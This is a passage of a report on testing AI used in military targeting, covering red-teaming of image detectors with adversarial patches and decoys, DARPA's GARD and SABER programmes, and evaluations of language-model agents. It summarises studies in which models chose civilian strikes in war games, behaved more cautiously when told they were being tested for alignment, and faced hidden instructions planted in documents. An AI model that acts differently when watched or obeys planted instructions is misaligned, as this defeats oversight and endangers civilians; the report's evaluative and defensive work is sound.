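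In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Both groups failed to take correct advice much more often, in about 44% and 45% of all trials. Rejecting correct advice is also dangerous, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

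The cadets' result is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. Cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for civilians, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. A difference remained in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it could come from West Point's teaching or from the kind of people who go there. Nobody in the experiment saw an explanation, had hundreds of alerts to review or faced an enemy.

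Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The label had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the difference shows that a claim about testing can raise reliance without any test results to support it. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the label were true.

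### Explainability or measured reliability?

Some lawyers treat explainability as a condition of lawful use. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that states must demonstrate compliance with international law "in a way that is explainable and verifiable". The duty to take precautions supports their case because it requires a commander to verify the particular truck being targeted, and an error rate over thousands of trucks does not verify any one of them. A commander who cannot learn what information a nomination is based on has little basis for questioning it.

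The opposing view is that a commander needs to know how often the system is right under present conditions, which doesn't require understanding how it works. An explanation may even weaken human review by making wrong outputs more convincing. Marijan cites scholars who call much of what explainable AI offers an "ersatz understanding". She also asks whether a commander needs to know how each part of a model connects to the others.

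The two sides disagree less about testing than this suggests. A precision of 9% gives an analyst reason to doubt every alert, but it doesn't show which 95 of the 1,094 are real. An explanation could help with that, and forces can test whether it does by checking if analysts who see it reject more false alerts than analysts who don't. Shoker and Dorsey also want forces to test the model, the operators and the pace of work together, because a model that does well on a static benchmark may do badly when people have seconds to review its output.

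On present evidence, a force should measure reliability first and should not count a persuasive explanation as a safeguard. Its engineers and investigators still need faithful explanations, and they have time to study them. Error rates can show that a detector fails on certain trucks, but no one can fix the fault until someone finds its cause, such as a ladder on the trucks.

### What a testable requirement would say

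Since the US Department of Defense test manual has no test of faithfulness, a stricter requirement could have four parts, with pass marks like these:

- On withheld images, removing the highlighted area changes the output for at least 80% of alerts. Removing a random area of the same size does so for no more than 10%.
- After engineers randomise the model's final layer, the correlation between the old and new heat maps is below 0.4.
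- When a false report planted in the database changes a target's rank, the explanation identifies that report at least 95% of the time.
- At the pace of real operations, analysts who see explanations approve no more false alerts than analysts who don't.

Under the zero-failure rule, the planted-report test needs only 59 independent cases to support the 95% figure, provided there are no omissions. The trial with analysts must be much larger. If they approve about 60% of false alerts, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, testers would need roughly 1,200 independent judgements per group for a good chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points. Testers should also record each analyst's decision before and after the explanation appears, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) did with drone operators, to see whether the explanation corrected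 a mistake or led the analyst to abandon a right answer.

### What speed and secrecy hide from the operator

Computing a heat map takes little time. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured about 0.9 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and 7.5 seconds for a slower method. Reading a model's written reasoning takes much longer. An analyst who reads four words a second can read 32 words in the eight seconds spent on the pickup. In Young's experiment, even the model with the shortest reasoning had a median trace of 827 tokens, or roughly 600 words, which would take two and a half minutes to read. The longest median would take about 12 minutes. Analysts working at a targeting cell's pace will therefore see a summary at best, and it may omit an influence that should have worried them.

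Secrecy removes more information from the explanation. If the truck's ranking depends partly on an intercepted phone call that the analyst is not cleared to know about, the screen may show only "other intelligence". The analyst then cannot judge whether the call was recent or came from the same informant as the farm-track entry. Leaving out the call also makes the explanation unfaithful to how the system ranked the truck, however well the explanation method did in tests.

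The software could show some facts about a hidden source without revealing its content, such as its age, whether it is independent of the other evidence, and how far the truck would fall in the ranking without it, which engineers can compute by rerunning the ranking. But even these details might help an enemy who captured the screen identify the source, so the agency that owns it may refuse. The display should then at least show that something has been withheld, so that the analyst can ask someone with the right clearance to review it before approving the target.

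## How can tests of sensor deception be made repeatable?

If a ladder on the roof made the detector score the family's pickup as a rocket launcher, an enemy who discovered this could exploit it. Forces use red teams to find out how easily a detector can be fooled. Suppose a red team fools the detector three times in a week. Three successes in five attempts would be alarming, but three in 500 might not be. Unless the team records the number of attempts, the distance, the light and the model version, the contractor can't later show that a fix worked, and a second team can't check the result.

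Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, report that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. They warn that it becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. They also see red teaming as critical thinking about a whole project, which no script can replace. An unscripted search is the best way to find a weakness that nobody has thought of. A repeatable test can then measure how often that weakness causes errors and check whether later versions still have it.

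### What testers try to deceive

An enemy can attack the detector itself, or manipulate the scene, the sensors, the data links or the training data. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's red-teaming programme SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model". The table shows what a test of each kind of deception measures and what testers need to compare the result with.

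| Deception | What testers measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Share of real launchers that the detector misses | The same launchers uncovered, in the same place and weather |
| Decoys | Share of decoys that the detector flags and analysts approve | Real launchers and ordinary trucks, mixed in with the decoys |
| Altered surfaces | Vehicles missed or given the wrong label | The same vehicles with a plain or random covering of the same size |
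| False position or radio signals | Error in the reported location, and whether the software warns of a conflict | The same route with true signals |
| Poisoned training data | Errors on the affected kinds of scene, and whether data checks catch the tampering | Several models trained on clean data |

False position signals could endanger the family even if the detector labelled every vehicle correctly. If the drone's estimate of its own location is off by 300 metres, the software may record a real launcher as being in their farmyard. Testing the detector on still images would not reveal this error.

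Tests of poisoned data are the hardest to repeat because training involves chance. According to the US Department of Defense test manual, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. If a model trained on poisoned data does worse than one trained on clean data, testers can't tell whether the poison or chance caused the gap. They have to train several models of each kind and compare the two groups.

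### A protocol for the truck detector

A protocol fixes in advance everything that could otherwise change between two tests. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The enemy wants to hide launchers or make civilian trucks look like them, and can alter vehicles and scenery but not enter the network |
| Access | Team A has the model file, and Team B has only public information |
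| Budget | Four people, ten working days, and the same computing time and money for each team |
| Fixed scenarios | 150 combinations of vehicle, deception, distance, angle, light and weather, each also run without the deception |
| Held-out scenarios | 150 more, which the contractor never sees |
| Scoring | The deception succeeds if the detector gives the wrong answer at a threshold of 0.70 for five seconds in a row |
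| Records | Model version, settings, random seeds, raw video, positions, weather and sun angle |
| Reruns | After any change to the model, the threshold or the sensor |

The threat model keeps the test relevant. Without one, a red team might spend its ten days on an attack that requires control of every pixel in the drone's video, even though an enemy with that much access to the network could do more harm in other ways than by disguising a truck.

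Testers should vary the attackers' access because nobody knows how much a real enemy has learned. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such knowledge in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They trained a simple model that sorted small photos into ten categories with 73% accuracy. Attackers with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. Attackers who had to guess its design and collect their own training data still cut it to 18%, not much better than random guessing, so keeping that model secret would have protected it very little. However, the attackers altered the images digitally, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case.

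A fixed budget makes results comparable between teams. It also lets testers report how much of the budget each success used, which a commander may find more useful than a success rate.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so recording it lets another team recreate a simulated scenario exactly. Testers can't recreate the clouds over an outdoor test range, so they have to record the conditions and keep the raw video, which they can play through each new version of the detector.

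Saved video makes quick reruns possible in wartime. Zhang and colleagues expect that after a force notices a deception, it will need days or weeks to develop countermeasures, but only hours to distribute a software update. A unit could run the saved video through the updated detector before installing it, and repeat the outdoor trials later. But the video contains only the old disguises, so it can't show whether the enemy could adapt to the update.

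### Did the fix work?

Suppose a red team tries 40 scenarios and fools the detector in six of them. The contractor retrains the detector, and the team repeats the same scenarios and fools it in two. The contractor reports that retraining cut successful deceptions by two-thirds.

The success rate fell from 15% to 5%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 7–29% before the fix and 1–17% after it. (These are Wilson intervals, which differ slightly from the exact intervals used earlier.) Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the fix had no effect and the eight successes were spread at random across the 80 trials, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 26% of the time. The test therefore doesn't establish that the fix worked, though it may have.

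If the true rates are 15% and 5%, testers need about 140 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is why the protocol above has 150 fixed scenarios. Forty passes over the same decoy on one afternoon, like video frames from a single flight, are not independent, so they count as far fewer than 40 trials.

Fixed scenarios also let testers compare the two versions scenario by scenario. In the best case for the contractor, the two remaining failures were among the original six, so four scenarios improved and none got worse. Even this is weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Six changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

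In the worst case, the contractor's fix removed all six original failures but introduced two new ones, yet the totals are identical. A report should therefore list the scenarios whose results changed as well as the totals, but the people who receive this list must not share the held-out scenarios with the contractor.

### Do laboratory deceptions work outdoors?

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reported one of the first real-world attacks on software that analyses aerial images, in which printed patterns made a detector less likely to recognise cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared how well such patterns worked in edited images and outdoors. They placed printed patterns on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, then filmed from about 40 metres up at one site and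 60 metres at another.

In edited images, the ground patterns lowered the detector's score for a car by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patterns. Outdoors, the roof patterns worked better. At the 40-metre site, cars with roof patterns kept 20–34% of their normal score, while cars with ground patterns kept 43% in one test and 75% in another. A red team that had only edited images would have wrongly warned the force that ground patterns were the greater threat.

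Results also varied widely with conditions. At the 60-metre site, cars with roof patterns kept 21% of their normal score in one test in the shade, but 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. The whole outdoor experiment used three cars and 7,351 frames, which is less than five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. It shows that such deception can work, but it is too small to establish how often it would.

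Woo and Lee also tested random patterns. On unaltered images from the 40-metre site, the detector's mean average precision (a standard summary of detection accuracy) was 56%. It fell to 6% with the designed pattern on the roof and to 20% with a random one. By this measure, simply covering part of the roof produced about 70% of the drop. Without this comparison, testers would have attributed the whole drop to the design.

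The choice of score can change which deception looks more effective. In the edited images, ground patterns lowered the average score for a car more than roof patterns did, but roof patterns lowered mean average precision slightly more, to 6% compared with 7.5% for ground patterns. Testers who choose the measure after seeing the results can pick the one that favours their side.

Printed patterns usually work less well from farther away because the camera can no longer resolve their details. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) found that altered traffic signs fooled a classifier about equally often from different angles, but less often from farther away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle and found that patterns worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. This result may matter for a security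 camera at a door, but it is poor evidence of how well the patterns would fool a drone high above a road.

Deceptions also tend to work less well in the real world than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) applied camouflage designed in a driving simulator to a 1:18 scale model of a car. The camouflage fooled three groups of image models 66%, 73% and 71% of the time, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. These rates are still high, but a controlled test on a small model doesn't reproduce many of the conditions that a full-sized vehicle would face in the field.

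Studies appear to disagree about whether bad weather weakens adversarial camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that fog and rain can hide the features that make a camouflage pattern work. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns against pedestrian detectors in five kinds of weather, from eight directions and at distances of 8 to 12 metres, and found the strongest effect in poor visibility. The results may differ because poor visibility also weakens the detector. In Woo and Lee's edited images, simulated weather alone cut mean average precision on unaltered cars from 56% to 34%. If a detector misses a camouflaged launcher in fog, testers can't attribute the miss to the camouflage until they have tested an uncamouflaged launcher in the same fog.

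*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which used printed posters to make driving software detect vehicles that weren't there, included no tests in rain or at night. The researchers expected the posters to work poorly in those conditions, but a defender should not rely on that expectation, because an enemy could use the posters on dry days.

These experiments justify testing for deception but do not provide a rate that a force could apply to its own detector. Laboratory results may overstate the danger at long range and understate it if the enemy has months to refine a disguise against a system it sees every day.

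### Training to the test

A fixed scenario library lets testers compare versions, but developers can also train against it. If the contractor knows that the library contains ladders on pickups, its engineers can add thousands of images of ladders to the training data. The next version could then pass the test but still be fooled when the enemy uses pipes instead.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes defences against deception as effective only against particular attacks. DARPA (2021) reported that researchers often expect a defence to work across many attacks, then discover that it fails against minor variations. Some early defences tried to remove deceptive patterns by compressing images or rebuilding them from small pieces. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who knew about these defences broke them.

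Hiding half of the scenarios from the contractor helps, but a hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true deception rate of 10%. If testers run 40 independent trials on each version, there is about an 81% chance that at least one version will be fooled no more than once. The contractor can then present the version that scored best by chance as an improvement, without having seen a test image. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions and testing the chosen version on new scenarios.

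The Department of Defense manual allows the independent test set to grow over time. Adding scenarios keeps the set relevant, but new scores can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. If testers add 50 harder scenarios and a new version of the detector scores lower than the old version did last year, the detector may still have improved. Testers can check by running both versions on the enlarged set, if someone has kept a working copy of the old one.

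Even with fresh scenarios, testers need attackers who know how the defence works and design new deceptions against it, as an enemy would. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They trained it on fewer than 1,000 images, hiding the backgrounds and placing random patterns on the cars so that it would learn to rely on more of each car. They tested it against attackers who didn't know about the defence and attackers who had the defended model. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on undisturbed cars. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and outdoor trials with printed patterns confirmed an improvement. They did not test cars or patterns partly hidden, for example by trees.

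Tests with adaptive attackers are harder to repeat, because a good team varies its attacks. A force can instead keep the rules the same, giving each new team the same access, budget, ten-day limit and definition of success. If one team attacks the old version of a detector and a more talented team attacks the new one, the results may reflect the teams' skill more than the detector's performance. It is fairer for several teams to attack both versions, with half starting on the old one and half on the new one.

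The force also needs to know whether its red team is competent. DARPA released deliberately weak defences, which it called "test dummies", so that evaluators could practise finding their faults. A programme could include one in a real exercise without telling the red team. If the team fails to break it, the team's failure to break the contractor's detector is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

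The fixed scenarios are quick enough to rerun after every update and can show that an old weakness has returned. The adaptive test is slow, so a force might run it once or twice a year and before using the system against a new enemy. The force should then add any deception that works to the fixed library and withhold some variations from the contractor.

### Why not just test cheap decoys?

Many military readers will think that most of this research has little practical relevance, because an enemy with a wooden launcher, a net or a tarpaulin has little need for a pattern that took weeks of computing to design. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, concluding that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, because such attacks require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. Majumdar and colleagues also note that real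 attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that, for an enemy already inside the network, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

Woo and Lee's random patterns fit this argument, since covering a roof with almost anything caused much of the drop in performance. Ukrainian forces' use of wooden rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles fits it too. But a missile fired at a decoy does not show whether software, a drone operator or both mistook it for a launcher. It also does not show how many decoys the Russians ignored, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

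The objection is a good reason to start with cheap deceptions, but repeatable tests are still just as necessary. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for future work, so their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover what may be the most common deception. They do point out that decoys can overwhelm the people who review alerts. In the earlier example, a good reviewer approved 95 real targets and about 100 false ones. If an enemy adds 100 decoys that fool both the detector and the reviewer, the share of approved targets that are real falls from about half to about a third.

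Sophisticated deceptions may also become cheaper. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker often doesn't need to steal the defender's model, because many detectors start from a publicly available one. A pattern designed against the public model may also work on the defender's version. Once the pattern is designed, each copy costs only as much as the printing.

A sensible red team would therefore test attacks in order of budget, starting with what a few soldiers could do in an afternoon with materials at hand, then what a workshop could produce in a week, and finally what specialists with computing power could do. If the detector fails at the first level, the force has little reason to pay for the third until the contractor has fixed the detector.

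The test should also include every sensor the unit would use. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensors, since a disguise that fools a camera may not fool radar. A wooden decoy launcher may look right in daylight but wrong in a thermal image. Testing with only the daylight camera would then make the system look worse than it is, while assuming that thermal images will always be available would make it look better.

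### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has approached these problems through two programmes. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences and ways to test them. Its researchers released Armory, a virtual testbed in which anyone can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test. They also released APRICOT, a set of images for studying how printed patterns affect object detectors in the real world. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The programme was due to wind down in the 2024 budget year, and the 2025 budget request included no money for it.

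GARD made laboratory tests easier to repeat, but it did not establish what would happen in the field. On the programme page for *SABER*, GARD's successor in this area, DARPA acknowledges that researchers have usually tested attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. It therefore calls the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "largely unknown". When DARPA announced SABER in March 2025, it quoted Bastian as saying that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack to cause harm in battle.

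*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. SABER aims to build a model red team that combines physical deception, attacks on AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment sets a baseline. The ground team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed, and the drone team tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail.

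DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes several parts of a repeatable protocol. Each experiment will last at least seven days, and the red team will work with four levels of access. DARPA will measure the team's use of computing power but not limit it. Asked whether it valued new and varied attacks more than repeatable ones, DARPA called novelty a "heavy focus" and said repeatability would be important too. That is reasonable for a programme meant to invent methods, but a military force comparing two versions of a detector would need to put repeatability first.

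SABER's main measure of the red team's effectiveness is

*R* = 1 / (θ*ₚP* + θ*ₜT* + θ*꜀C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, *P* is 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost, expressed on a common scale, of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. The red team aims to raise *R* above its baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in successive experiments.

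Combining damage, time and cost in one number can produce odd results. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed and has a time and cost of 0.5 each scores 2. An attack that does nothing, so that *P* is 1, but has a time and cost of 0.1 each scores higher, at 2.5. Different weights could prevent this, but reporting the three parts separately is safer. *R* also measures the red team's progress, so it is weak evidence of whether the vehicle has become safer. DARPA excludes improving the defence from the programme, but it will share feedback with the vehicle's developers. If they act on it between experiments, a change in *R* will reflect both sides' work.

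The programme is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February, and the contract database HigherGov lists one for Lockheed Martin that month worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. SIGNAL Media describes four months of planning before the first nine-month exercise. If planning began with the February contracts, the ground exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of that year. No exercise results appear to be public yet, and DARPA must approve any publication by the contractors.

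Even full results would leave much of targeting untested. SABER excludes generative AI, and testers who see a ground vehicle slow down under attack learn little about whether a detector would mistake a family's pickup for a launcher. The drone exercise comes closer to testing targeting because it can include strike missions. But a mission failure rate would combine navigation errors with attacks on the wrong target, so testers would need to report the two separately.

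## How are language models and agents in targeting work tested?

An image detector gives each object a label and a score, which testers can compare with the right answer. A language model in a headquarters writes text, and may summarise 40 intelligence reports, rank the targets in them or draft a plan for striking those targets. A model running as an agent can also call other tools, keep a memory and carry out many steps by itself.

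In June 2026 the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues quote the department's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It is unclear what that testing will involve, because the department's AI test manual excludes generative AI.

### Why tests for image detectors don't fit

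Testers usually sort cases into classes and try a few from each. Richard and colleagues show how this can fail for an agent that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "reassignments", so a tester might check only the harmless one and assume the other is fine too.

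An agent's output varies between runs, and each step supplies the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan. Errors also become more likely as the number of steps grows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Testers who check only the final plan can miss a bad step, such as a skipped approval, when the plan itself is good.

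Testers also can't fully control what the agent reads, because it chooses which databases and reports to consult. If its plans are worse in a test with bad weather, the weather may have made planning harder, or the agent may have consulted different sources. The agent can also follow instructions in the text it retrieves, which a truck detector that only outputs labels can't do.

### Red Lines and Grey Zones

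In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts to see what language models would choose to strike. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country took three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, with ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The countries had no real names, and only the region differed between settings.

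Drinkall used two legal measures and two moral ones. The first legal measure is the number of strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, which would appear to violate the principle of distinction. The second is the number of strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, which may be lawful but require a careful judgement about proportionality. The moral measures are the average death toll per strike and the highest toll in each simulation. Both use an assumed toll for each dual-use or civilian target, based on three real attacks and ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

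| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama struck civilian targets in significantly more simulations than either of the other models. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets. The percentages are rough because each model had only 30 simulations. The 95% interval is about 47–83% for Llama and 6–35% for Gemini.

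The region made no detectable difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets, but two models chose more strikes on dual-use targets in some regions than in others. Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o chose 41% more in Eastern Europe, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten simulations per model and region, a smaller bias could easily go undetected.

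The models did much better than chance at avoiding civilian targets. In each simulation, six countries took three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices in total. Choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. But chance is far too low a standard for a headquarters, since even one recommendation to bomb a hospital is serious.

The simulations also differ from staff work. The models played whole countries, and half the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same scenarios for comparison. Across all models, assumed deaths per strike rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. This rise is useful evidence for testers because a test that poses one question at a time could not have revealed it.

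### Do newer models behave differently?

The best newer models follow the law in most test cases, but nobody can yet say how much models have improved, because later benchmarks measure different things from earlier ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models wrote their own plans, and AI graders scored these against checklists written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31–39%. Compressing one of them to save memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%.

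The gaps between the top models may not mean much. The three graders, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models graded. In a check on 27 scenarios, the graders agreed with human experts' verdicts 85–93% of the time with the checklists and 67–78% without them.

Refusal rates were a poor measure of safety. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. Refusals also varied by region. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although these were just as violent. Military staff relying on such a model could therefore lose its help in one region but not in another.

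A model can answer questions about the rules correctly and still break them in a simulation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4%, but it had chosen civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models, including GPT-5.2, readily threatened to use nuclear weapons but rarely started an all-out nuclear war. They never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

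Rerunning Drinkall's simulations with current models would be the most direct way to measure progress. This should not be difficult, because Drinkall published the action list and sample prompts.

### What if a model knows it is being tested?

All these results would be less reassuring if models behaved better in tests than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. Forecasts of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost were each low or high, which made 32 combinations. Each model judged every combination ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

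That sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the biggest influence on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths were the biggest influence on 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because the chance of success counted for less. The weight on civilian deaths, relative to each model's range of answers, did not clearly change.

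The sentence could also change which model a buyer prefers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored an above-average 26.8 without it but only 0.06 with it. A buyer who announced the test would have concluded that this model would almost never start a war.

Chupilkin's experiment shows how models react when someone tells them about a test. It does not measure how often they recognise one by themselves, though Chupilkin cites earlier research showing that they sometimes can. Military benchmarks may be easy to recognise as tests. Drinkall removed the names of real countries, as did Li and colleagues, and a model may recognise a war between unnamed countries as an exercise.

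Chupilkin recommends comparing results from obvious tests with results from less obvious ones. A force could also hide test cases among routine requests on a training network, using the same format and the same kinds of attachments. If the model does worse on the hidden cases, the force should rely on those results.

### The August 2026 framework for agents

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind established tests, including that repeated trials are independent, that the system's objective stays fixed and that well-tested parts will work together. They conclude that tests can't currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control", but may support narrower ones. The table lists their ten claims, with an invented test for each.

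| Claim | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role | Test planning only for the region and tasks in which the unit will use it |
| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps | Look for skipped approvals even when the final plan is good |
| Software enforces critical limits | Try to make the agent send a strike order, which separate software should block |
| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeat one task many times before fielding, then compare later runs |
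| Testers can find the cause of a change | Alter one memory entry at a time and rerun the task |
| Corrections reach everything they should | Withdraw a false report and time how long the affected plans take to change |
| Agents work safely together | Retest the whole group when a new agent joins |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Distort a message and see what the next agent does |
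| Staff can trace errors | Insert a known error and ask staff to find its source |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Compare the group's actions with what each agent did alone |

Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and Richard and colleagues did no experiments. Researchers have tried some of the underlying methods on civilian systems, and the results support testing agents together. In one experiment Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got harmful output 43% of the time. Richard and colleagues also cite a finding that seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so small tests of these methods may mostly measure noise.

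The framework leaves out how well people supervise agents. Richard and colleagues explain that testers must know how reliable an agent is before they can judge whether its operators trust it too much.

### Did the agent understand the order?

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to test whether an agent understands orders as they were meant. For example, a commander might tell an agent to "watch the farm track and deal with any launchers", meaning that it should report them, but the agent might add them to a strike list. In the test, military operators write typical orders in their usual language and record exactly what each one means. A red team then prepares misleading versions of the situation, with false intelligence, false sensor data or instructions hidden in documents. The agent receives each order in both the normal and the misleading situation. Evaluators use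 its actions and, if available, its written reasoning to compare what it understood with what the operators meant.

For *N* orders, the score is

score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ *d*(intended meaning, agent's meaning),

where *d* is 0 if the meanings match and 1 if they are completely different. The buyer sets the pass mark.

An average score can hide a dangerous mistake. An agent that understands 99 orders perfectly but mistakes "watch" for "strike" in the hundredth still scores 0.99. A force should therefore set a separate limit for dangerous misunderstandings. Someone must also decide how far apart two meanings are, and Sahoo acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

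An agent's actions may not show what it understood. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) distinguishes misreading a request from failing to carry it out. If someone asks who designed a building, answering "an architect" misreads the question, while naming the wrong architect is a failed attempt to answer it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that three of the six models tested represented a sender's intention internally without acting on it. Neither paper concerns military orders, but the distinction matters when fixing an agent's errors. Clearer orders may prevent a misreading, but they won't help an agent that understood the order and searched the wrong road. Evaluators could ask the agent to restate each order before acting and score the restatement and the action separately, though a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

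Sahoo also proposes measuring whether corrections work by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. In an invented example, a commander tells drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4, below the proposed minimum of 0.6 for a moderate correction. Such a change in behaviour is easier to measure than meaning. Sahoo reports no trial of either test.

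### False reports, hidden instructions and repeated runs

Red teams can test agents with much the same protocol as for sensor deception, with documents in place of decoys. They might add a false report that the family's farm track is a launch site, or a document with hidden instructions to leave out signs of civilians. They run each case with and without the planted material and record whether the agent used it, warned about it or changed the plan. Checking a document's format doesn't show whether its content is safe.

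Li and colleagues tested how well models plan when information is missing or contradictory. Removing 40% of the information in a scenario lowered Claude Opus 4.6's plan-quality score from 0.84 to 0.74, and replacing the same share with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict, so testers should give models credit for pointing out contradictions.

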